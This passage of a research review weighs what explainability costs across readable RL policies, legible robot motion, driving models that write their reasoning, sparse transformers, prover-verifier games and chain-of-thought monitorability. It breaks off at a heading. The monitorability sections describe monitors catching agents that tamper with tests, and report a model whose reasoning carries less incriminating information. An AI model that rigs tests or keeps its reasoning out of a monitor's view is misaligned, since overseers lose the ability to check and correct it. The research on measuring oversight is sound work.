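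Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar in a grid world where an earlier team had reported that programs kept working on much larger grids but networks didn't. The programs had seen only a few facts, such as whether the square ahead was clear, while one of the networks had seen the entire grid. A plain network given the same few facts and its own last action scored perfectly on four of five tasks on a 100 by 100 grid, while the programs did so on two. A designer can choose the speed and the inputs for any policy, so neither should count as a benefit of readability.

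### Which kind of readable policy?

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran by far the largest comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled expert neural networks from a public collection into about 40,000 policies for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated walking or swimming robots, and four Atari games described as lists of objects. Each policy was a linear formula, an ordinary decision tree, an oblique tree (which tests weighted sums of inputs), or a very small neural network.

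Comparing a tree with a small network requires a measure that fits both. The team rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each sum and comparison written out one after another, and measured how long the computer took to choose one action and how many bytes the program occupied. Time represents the effort of following one decision, and size represents the effort of reading the whole policy, which a count of nodes doesn't distinguish. Both are proxies for simulatability, measured without human participants. Trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by time, because a decision follows only one path through the tree. However, a small network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

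No policy class gave the best compromise on every task. By either proxy, a small network did best on LunarLander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft gently, and a tree did best on Pong. Greater interpretability didn't necessarily lower the reward. On LunarLander, policies could get simpler up to a point without losing reward, and on Pong, only policies above a certain level of interpretability won the game. But no student of any class solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state consists of 180 numbers. The number of inputs was the best single predictor of how interpretable a good policy for a task would be.

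The students almost always matched their experts on the classic control tasks, but on average they did not match them on the robots and the Atari games. A designer can reasonably expect to find a readable policy that does the job when the system observes eight well-chosen numbers, but not when it observes hundreds, as the delivery robot does with its camera.

### Reward at each size of tree

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, which is still under revision, Ringer and Tokic (2026) tracked single decision trees as they pruned them. They first distilled networks for ten tasks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves, the end points that each specify an action. On several tasks, distillation lost almost no performance. The tree for a simulated swimmer scored 355, the same as its network. On LunarLander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149, perhaps because the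 network had fitted peculiarities of its training. Scores fell sharply for the two running robots, from 8,898 to 5,023 for the half-cheetah and from 3,917 to 1,815 for a two-legged walker. These robots need smoothly varying forces at several joints at once, and a tree with a fixed action at each leaf can only approximate that in steps. The VIPER tree that lost just 4% on the half-cheetah had roughly five times as many leaves and was copying a much weaker controller.

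Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their best method counts how often the policy passes through each node, removes a batch of the least-visited nodes, and runs the policy again. If the reward stays above a set minimum, the method keeps the change; otherwise it halves the batch and tries again. The minimum is necessary because a rarely visited node may be the one that prevents a crash, the same problem VIPER's weights address. These are selected pruning steps for a version of LunarLander in which the engines can fire at any strength. The network scored 262, and a score of 200 counts as solving the task.

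| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 90% |
| 769 | 231 | 88% |
| 654 | 219 | 83% |
| 126 | 164 | 62% |
| 116 | 138 | 52% |
| 32 | 206 | 78% |
| 29 | 185 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves scores far better than the one with 116, so reward doesn't fall steadily as the tree shrinks. Any tree between these two sizes that scores less than 206 is both larger and worse than the 32-leaf tree. Pruning may have removed branches that did harm. Luck may also have played a part, because the rewards vary by 90 to 165 points around each average and the 32-leaf tree stands out from its neighbours with 31 and 33 leaves. A team would want to fly the 32-leaf tree many more times before trusting it. The estimated loss of reward from making the lander readable also depends on where pruning stops, and drops from half at 116 leaves to about a fifth at 32.

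### A proof for mazes

All these results depend on how well somebody searched. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, instead prove that for one kind of task a readable policy can be as good as any policy. The task is to reach a goal in the fewest steps around *k* obstacles in a space of *d* dimensions. Some optimal policy for this task is a decision tree of depth at most proportional to log *k* + 2^*d*.

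In two dimensions, the construction extends the sides of every rectangular obstacle into lines across the whole map and adds a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. These lines cut the map into rectangles, each either empty or blocked. Mansour and colleagues prove that an optimal route can always go from the starting point to a corner of its rectangle and then from crossing to crossing until it reaches the goal. A standard shortest-path algorithm computes the distance to the goal from each crossing. The tree first locates the robot's rectangle, halving the list of possible lines with each test, and then compares the total distance to the goal through each corner of that rectangle, at most four in all.

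The proof assumes that the obstacles are stationary boxes aligned with the axes, that the robot moves one unit at a time along an axis, and that the designer has a complete map. The only noise is a fixed chance that the robot stays where it is. The questions in the tree may involve weighted sums of coordinates. These conditions nearly hold in a warehouse at night, but not on a pavement with people on it.

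The most important assumption here is that a tree is "interpretable" if it is shallow. With 100 obstacles there can be 201 lines in each direction. The tree needs about eight questions to place the robot between two vertical lines, eight more for the horizontal lines and three to choose a corner, so a person could follow any single decision in about twenty steps. But the complete tree has to cover some 40,000 rectangles. Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues call such trees interpretable only because they are trees. The objection is fair if the reader wants to understand the whole policy, but weaker if an investigator wants to know why the robot turned left at one spot. Even then, the tree compares distances that another algorithm computed beforehand, so the investigator would learn that the left-hand corner was closer to the goal but not why it was closer.

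### Motion that shows where the robot is going

*Generating Legible Motion* (2013), by the roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, distinguishes predictable motion, which is what an observer who already knows a robot's goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. The two can conflict. If two cups stand side by side, the most efficient reach for the right-hand one is predictable, but for most of the movement it looks like a reach for either cup.

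Their model assumes that people expect efficient movement. After seeing the robot travel from its start *S* to its present position *Q*, the observer assigns to each possible goal *G* a probability proportional to

P(*G*) × exp(−cost of the path so far − V(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−V(*S*, *G*))

where V is the lowest cost of getting from a point to that goal. A goal becomes less likely if the path so far would have been a wasteful way to approach it. The legibility of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early moments:

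legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) (*T* − *t*) d*t* / ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*

where *T* is the time at which the robot arrives. The planner looks for the path with the highest legibility whose cost stays below a limit β.

Suppose the delivery robot is crossing a square towards a wall 10 m ahead. The wall has two doors, 2 m left and 2 m right of centre, and the robot is heading for the right-hand one. The observer starts undecided between them, and cost is distance in metres. The table gives the observer's confidence in the right-hand door when the robot is halfway to the wall, for a straight route and for two routes that first swing out to the right.

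| Route | Length | Confidence in the correct door |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.2 m | 68% |
| By way of a point 3 m right of centre | 10.9 m | 88% |
| By way of a point 6 m right of centre | 14.2 m | 95% |

The first detour lengthens the path by 0.7 m and adds about 20 percentage points. The next lengthens it by a further 3.3 m and adds fewer than 8. In practice the wide route would probably do worse than 95%, because a real observer can think of goals that aren't in the model and may decide that the robot isn't going to either door. Dragan and Srinivasa tested people who had no experience of robots and found that exaggerating the path made the goal easier to guess up to a limit, beyond which people became confused and less confident. The limit β therefore helps the observer as well as saving energy, and a designer has to find it by testing.

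In a case like this one, legible motion therefore adds a few per cent to the distance a robot travels, and the increase doesn't depend on how the robot computes its path.

### Choosing between an odd plan and an explanation

Sometimes the best plan looks wrong to people because they lack a fact that the robot's map contains. The robot can then follow the plan they expect, at some cost, or follow the best plan and supply the missing facts. Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and Subbarao Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017), combine the two options in one objective. The planner chooses a plan and an explanation together to minimise

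number of facts explained + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan)

on the condition that, once the person has heard the explanation, the chosen plan is the best one by her own lights. The weight α is the number of facts the designer would have the robot explain to save one unit of cost.

Suppose a dispatcher is watching the delivery robot on a map, and it can take any of three routes. She believes that the main road takes 9 minutes, that the park takes 12, and that steps block the canal path. She is right about the park, but roadworks have slowed the main road to 16 minutes, and the canal path now has a ramp and takes 10.

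If the robot takes the main road, it has nothing to explain, but the trip takes 6 minutes longer than by the canal path, the best route. If it mentions only the roadworks, the park becomes the best route she knows of, though it takes 2 minutes longer than the canal path. To justify the canal path, the robot has to mention both the roadworks and the ramp, because if she knew only about the ramp, she would still prefer the main road, expecting it to take 9 minutes.

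| Route | Facts explained | Minutes lost | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 0.4 | Total at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0 | 6 | **0.6** | 2.4 | 6 |
| Park | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | **1.8** | 3 |
| Canal path | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The robot takes the main road if α is below 0.25, the park if α is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the canal path if α is above 0.5. All three routes are on the Pareto frontier.

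The method depends on an accurate model of what the dispatcher believes, which is harder to obtain than a map. It also treats all facts as equally burdensome to hear. With a low α, the robot's behaviour looks sensible to the dispatcher only because she is misinformed. She would not object when it set off down the main road, and she would not learn about the roadworks until it arrived 7 minutes later than she expected.

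### Cars that write down their reasons

Driving on public roads combines the hardest parts of the problem: camera images, other people who move, and decisions within fractions of a second. *Glass-Box Automated Driving* (Bellone, Sell and Soe, 2025), a position paper without measurements, argues that a fully transparent self-driving car is probably impractical. It divides the car into layers. Engineers have long been able to write and analyse the controllers that hold a speed or follow a given path. Route planning can also be inspected if the long-range planner leaves out the physics. The difficult layers are perception and the prediction of what other road users will do, because nobody has a workable set of equations for them and neural networks do better than anything else.

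They recommend a hybrid in which readable rules make decisions such as when to change lanes, while networks detect the other cars. They also think that shuttles and delivery vehicles in restricted areas could manage with simple models. The hybrid is sensible and fits the distillation results, in which readable policies did well when other software had already turned the scene into a few meaningful numbers. But the detection networks remain opaque, and many of the errors start in detection, such as when the delivery robot mistook a shadow for a kerb.

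Bellone and colleagues are scornful of another remedy, having the car describe its decisions in words. They say that such text, often produced by a language model that is itself a black box, describes the situation without helping anyone debug the system and can be badly misleading. Several companies and laboratories have taken this approach anyway, and some have had the model write its reasoning before it chooses a trajectory, so that the text could in principle affect the driving.

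NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a driving model that takes in camera images, writes a short account of what in the scene calls for which manoeuvre, and then passes its internal state to a separate component that produces the path. NVIDIA reports that planning was up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases than with a baseline that produced only trajectories, and that the model responded within 99 milliseconds in a car on the road. There is no trade-off between explainability and performance in these figures, but the model also learned from driving scenes annotated with causes, and some of the gain may come from those annotations rather than from writing the text while driving. *AdaThinkDrive* (2025) notes that in simple scenes, reasoning takes computing time without improving the decision. Its model, which learns when to reason, outperformed versions that always or never did.

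A driving model's text can agree with its trajectory without determining it. NVIDIA trained its model with a reward for agreement between the two and reports that consistency rose by 37%. This helps prevent failures such as a car that writes "yield to the cyclist" and then accelerates. But the text and trajectory can agree because both follow from the same internal state, in which case deleting the text would not change the trajectory.

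*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether driving models rely on written reasoning when they plan. The researchers trained models on scenes with reasoning attached, then removed different parts of the information. The quality of the plans dropped sharply without the car's own speed and route but hardly changed without the reasoning. They concluded that the reasoning was largely a by-product of training and that the models planned mainly from the other inputs. The result applies to the models they trained, not to Alpamayo-R1, whose training rewards consistency directly. Still, it means that a passenger or an investigator can't assume that the sentence on the screen is the reason the car braked. If removing the text leaves the driving unchanged, then generating it takes time but otherwise does little to the car's performance, and its faithfulness is in doubt for the same reason.

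## What does explainability cost in language models and the agents built on them?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent built on one works in a loop in which the model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it, and the model continues from the result. The model takes in thousands of tokens and has millions or billions of weights, so distilling it into a readable decision tree is unrealistic. Researchers have instead tried to make its weights easier to trace, its answers easier to check, or its written reasoning easier to monitor. All of these approaches have drawbacks, which researchers have measured in different units.

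### Setting most of the weights to zero

Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers alternately copy information between positions in the text and process each position separately. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each unit affects many others, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this tangle by leaving each unit only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end.

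The models learned from Python code. To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, and then did the following:

1. Take one task, such as deciding whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark.
2. Search for the smallest set of units that can still do the task to a fixed standard when every other unit is frozen at its average value. This set is the circuit for the task.
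3. Count the circuit's edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect its units.
4. Repeat for the other tasks and take the geometric mean of the counts.

The geometric mean prevents one very large circuit from dominating the result. For example, two circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary average of 505. Pretraining loss measures capability, and it is lower when the model predicts the next token better.

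When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank the circuits further but made its predictions worse. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant shrank the circuits and improved the predictions. More training text also improved the predictions but generally enlarged the circuits.

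The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 edges. Near the start of the network, one unit detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, a component that copies information between positions finds where the first unit was active and copies the second unit's value from there. That value determines the closing mark. A person can follow this, but each of the three circuits that the team interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's time.

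A second circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, and a high average means that one list is inside another. A very long list dilutes this average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. This is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count, because Gao and colleagues used the explanation to predict an error that nobody had seen.

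### The price in computing

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable capability. Much of the difference comes from hardware, because graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. According to Gao and colleagues, an H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software and a training method that left fewer units permanently inactive could each recover some of the loss. But Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones, and that nobody will be able to train an interpretable model at the frontier of capability this way.

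Size is the other limit, since Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The models in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) are larger, with about 416 million weights, but even the sparsest has one nonzero weight in ten, about a hundred times the share in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

One way to avoid losing performance is to leave the capable model dense and train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values at each layer. In two early tests, the team changed one readable unit in the sparse model, translated the change across the bridge, and shifted the dense model's output in the expected direction. For example, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. If this worked at scale,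 the dense model would keep its performance, and the company would need the sparse model only while studying the dense one. But the sparse model would be a post-hoc explanation, and somebody would have to show that it was faithful to the dense model.

### Whether the small circuits are real

Faithfulness is also in doubt for the sparse models themselves. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates the main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the model computes. This could happen because the search looks for any small set of units that gets the task right with the rest of the network frozen, and that set might do so in a way that the complete network doesn't use.

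Gao and colleagues checked that deleting a circuit from the complete model ruined the model's performance on the task. This shows that the circuit's units matter, but the reason may differ from the one shown in the diagram. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that freezing units at their average is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one. The bracket circuit has stronger support than the others because its prediction held in the complete model. For the remaining tasks, the 16-fold figure is best read as a gain in how easy the circuits are to follow. Whether those circuits faithfully describe the model's computation is still unknown.

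Setting many weights to zero doesn't guarantee simpler computation either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared a dense image-recognition transformer with ones that had many of their weights pruned. Circuits used 7.3% of the main computing units in the dense model and 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned models.

In a July 2026 follow-up that did not use circuits, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description could state when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 rules for those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". They then switched the weight back on only where a given rule applied. With a good rule, this restores most of the lost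 performance, while switching the weight on only where the rule does not apply restores little. A rule may apply to at most half of all positions, because one that always applied would restore all the lost performance without explaining when the weight matters.

The table shows first the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on the text the language model used to write the rule, and then the percentage that passed reliably across ten fresh samples.

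| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same architecture. Sparsity raises the reliable rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. The abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches neither column, so the strict figures are safer to use. By those figures, at least 85% of the surviving weights in the sparse models have no reliable short description. A rule of this kind also identifies only when a weight matters, not what it does.

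### The legibility tax

People who use a language model may not care how its weights work if they can check its answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct and would notice any errors. Legibility in this sense differs from an explanation of the model, because a reader can verify a proof without knowing how anyone found it. The term has a separate meaning in robotics, where legible motion reveals the robot's goal.

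Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, began to solve each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Paid reviewers had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training, and their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking would have been most useful.

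The remedy was to reward solutions that a much weaker model could check. Training alternated between teaching a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and teaching the large model, the prover, to write solutions the verifier would accept. In half of its attempts, the prover had to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from in the next round. The verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with only a ten-thousandth produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow, while one as large as the prover produced a strong prover whose solutions were also hard to follow.

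After several rounds of training, reviewers could judge the prover's solutions as well as they could judge those of the model it started from, and the prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, about 60% against 80% according to a later paper, and this difference is the legibility tax.

That later paper, Kim and Lee (2026), *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, attributes the legibility tax partly to asking one model to do two jobs. Kim and Lee first train a solver only for correct answers, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's final answer, so it can't sacrifice correctness for clarity. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar separation.

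With a solver and translator based on Llama-2-7b-chat, an openly available model from Meta, the results on 1,024 school mathematics problems were as follows.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy fell from about 35 points to a tenth of a point, but this required training a second model and running it on every solution. The single prover may be an unfairly weak baseline, since it fell much further behind than the original one had. Kim and Lee point out that it had no space for reasoning before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of the lost accuracy.

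They call the translator "faithful" because it kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test cases. This is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, since the translation could reach the same answer by steps the solver never took. They report that the translations were shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check. This matters because the solver is wrong 43% of the time, so nearly half of the translations support a wrong answer, and it isn't known how many of those errors a reader with 45 seconds would catch. The result shows that a system can rewrite its answers and keep its accuracy, but it doesn't show that the rewriting helps readers.

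### Scoring what a monitor can see

An agent often does things that nobody can check from its final answer, such as editing hundreds of files. Many recent language models are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and predict whether the agent has, for example, rigged the tests its code was supposed to pass. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict specified properties of a model's behaviour from what the observer can see.

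Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a chain of thought in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. Monitorability also doesn't require the chain of thought to be completely faithful. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text omits part of the computation, but any monitor that can supply that step can still follow it.

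The same OpenAI team had introduced a score for monitorability in December 2025. As Guan, Wang and colleagues define it in *Monitoring Monitorability*, it is

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. A perfect monitor scores 1, one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

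The reason for this choice is that models misbehave at different rates, and most common measures change with the rate. For example, if half of the cases are bad, a monitor that correctly classifies 99% of bad cases and 99% of good ones has an F1 score, a standard measure for classifiers, of 0.99. If only one case in a thousand is bad, most of the monitor's alarms are false and its F1 score is about 0.17, although neither the monitor nor the model has become harder to read. The product of the monitor's accuracy on bad cases and its accuracy on good cases is 0.98 in both situations.

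The suite has 13 evaluations, and how the score works varies slightly by type of evaluation. In some, the researchers change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a hint that the answer is D, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model. They can't label individual cases, because the model might have chosen D anyway. Suppose it picks D on 25% of runs without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, so a monitor that flags 60/85, or 71%, of the D answers gets full marks for true positives. If the model followed the hint on 80% of runs and guessed on the rest, the hint caused 94% of the D answers, and the monitor could miss a quarter of those without losing marks.

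In other evaluations, there are only a few known ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to recognise that a correct answer came from one of them. These evaluations have no reliable negative cases, so the team sets the true negative rate to 1. A monitor that always answered yes would then score perfectly, so the team checked its monitors separately on invented negatives. The remaining evaluations have clear labels. For instance, if code passes the tests for an impossible task, the model must have tampered with the tests.

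### The monitorability tax

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only the agent's actions and final answers. Longer chains of thought also tended to be easier to monitor. A company can therefore make a model easier to monitor by setting it to reason for longer, which uses more computing but usually improves its answers too.

The harder choice is between models of different sizes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a family of models whose initial training used amounts of computing that differed by up to a factor of a hundred. The researchers gave all of them the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted its monitorability against its average pass rate on tests in those fields. At the same pass rate, a smaller model that reasoned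 for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger model that reasoned briefly. A likely reason is that a larger network does more computation per token, so it can do more of the work without writing it down.

OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for two costs, which are easier to separate with invented numbers.

| Option | Computing per answer | Pass rate | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1 unit | 60% | 0.50 |
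| Large model, longer reasoning | 4 units | 70% | 0.65 |
| Small model, much longer reasoning | 4 units | 67% | 0.80 |

A company that switches from the first option to the third gains on both goals but pays four times as much for computing. If it was going to spend the four units anyway, its alternative was the second option, and the tax is the 3 points of pass rate it gives up by choosing the third. OpenAI describes the real loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as large, and its chart shows examples of both.

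The study trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results didn't fit the pattern of the others, so part of that pattern may be chance. The test tasks came from the same fields as the training, and the small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which would matter when a person is watching an agent and even more when a robot is in traffic. Still, this is the closest thing to a measured frontier for reasoning models, and a company can move along it by changing two settings, without inventing a new kind of network.

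An option that uses less computing is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint in a meaningful way, and have the monitor read the resulting reasoning. In preliminary tests this improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The follow-up doesn't change the model's answer to the user, and extra computing is needed only for cases that seem to need a closer look.

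### Legibility and coverage

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give each chain of thought two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the text, and coverage measures whether it contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. The two scores can differ. A complete proof in a language the user doesn't know gets 0 for legibility but may get 4 for coverage, and a fluent paragraph that skips the main step scores well on legibility and badly on coverage.

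A language model assigns the scores from written instructions, so the method costs little to run. The scores cover only hard problems that the model being tested solved correctly. On easy problems, a model may not need its chain of thought, and on problems it got wrong, the text may be muddled simply because the model's reasoning was. These are the average scores for five models, as percentages of the maximum.

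| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Emmons and colleagues consider the differences between the models mostly negligible. Because every score is so close to the maximum, developers can use the measure to detect that something has gone wrong, but it is little help in ranking models that are working normally. It also doesn't show how much performance is lost by making a model more explainable, because nobody varied a model's capability and measured how the two scores changed. The two scores make a problem easier to locate than OpenAI's product does. A low product could mean that the chain of thought is either garbled or incomplete, and a developer would fix those differently.

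### Monitorability in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI committed to publishing monitorability results in the system cards (developers' reports on their tests of new models) for its future frontier reasoning models. It also added results to the cards of four earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4.

Guan and colleagues also corrected how they calculate the monitorability score. In evaluations that add a hint or make a similar change, the model answers each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. With so few runs, a change that has no effect will often seem to have one, and the monitor is then penalized for missing an influence that didn't exist. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the change had an effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. In one evaluation, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a frontier model's training, but with the new method those late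 results were too noisy to report.

The December paper concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability, but this was based on only two training runs, and OpenAI warned that larger runs might differ. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. When the monitor could see the full context, Astra scored significantly lower than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

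Shorter chains of thought are usually harder to monitor, so length might have explained the whole decline if the comparison had not been made at equal lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes another passage of the card, which describes the decline as a drop in how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains. In Google DeepMind's terms, that sounds more like lower coverage than lower legibility. It would fit the idea that more capable networks do more of their work internally, but Astra and Sol differ in too many ways for comparing them to establish the cause.

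For the same reason, the decline doesn't measure the monitorability tax. Astra is newer and harder to monitor than Sol, but comparing them gives only two data points, and the tax depends on which other options were available at the same pass rate or with the same amount of computing. A company that wanted Sol's monitorability could keep using Sol, but it would give up whatever Astra does better on the company's own tasks.

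Further training may also help avoid the trade-off. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep information about its eventual output in its chain of thought. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it. In ordinary models, it improved monitors' predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. To measure how much such training reduces task performance, a developer would have to compare pass rates before and after it at the same reasoning length, since longer reasoning alone tends to raise both the pass rate and the monitorability score.

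## Do explanations improve what people and machines achieve together?

The losses measured so far are in the system's own performance. When a person supervises the system, what matters is how well they perform together, so a small loss in the machine's performance could be worthwhile if the person makes good use of the explanation.

Suppose an operator watches the delivery robot through its camera and can override it. The robot stops and shows her a heat map with the shadow in red. She can see that there is no kerb, so the map has helped her catch an error. After a few weeks she may also learn that the robot misreads shadows on sunny afternoons but is otherwise reliable, so she knows when to look closely. But an explanation can also do harm. A message such as "kerb detected, 12 cm high" might convince her that there is a kerb when there isn't. Reading it also takes time and attention away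 from watching the pavement.

Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that only makes people agree more often will reduce underreliance and increase overreliance. Experiments therefore need to separate cases where the system was right from cases where it was wrong.

### Apartment prices with the model in view

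Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression. Some saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

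In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact black box. People with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone, so following it more closely would have helped.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

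Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers kept people from noticing how odd the apartment was, and the other two experiments suggest the same. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model if they hadn't read the warning, but made no significant difference if they had. Both changes are easy to make, and neither involves explaining the model better.

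The formula did help the researchers themselves. They saw from it that the model overvalued bathrooms, and used this to design the apartments that would expose the mistake. An engineer could look for the delivery robot's mistakes in the same way before it goes out on the street, even if the same information would distract the operator later.

### Reviews and law-school questions

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI would have raised their scores, and the AI would have been even more accurate alone. Designers want complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

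Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people, leaving about 100 in each condition after screening. Participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which consisted of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short argument by a human expert for the questions.

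On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the machine's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. On all three tasks, people and the machine together were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations never improved accuracy significantly over showing only the recommendation and confidence.

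For beer reviews and law questions, the averages combine two opposite effects, because explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, the explanation instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help and so learned to rely on it less.

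The researchers also tried showing the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with those recommendations, but they still had to find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Highlights chosen by a human expert were not significantly better than the software's, so the poor quality of automatic explanations is probably not the main problem.

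### When the machine is the better partner

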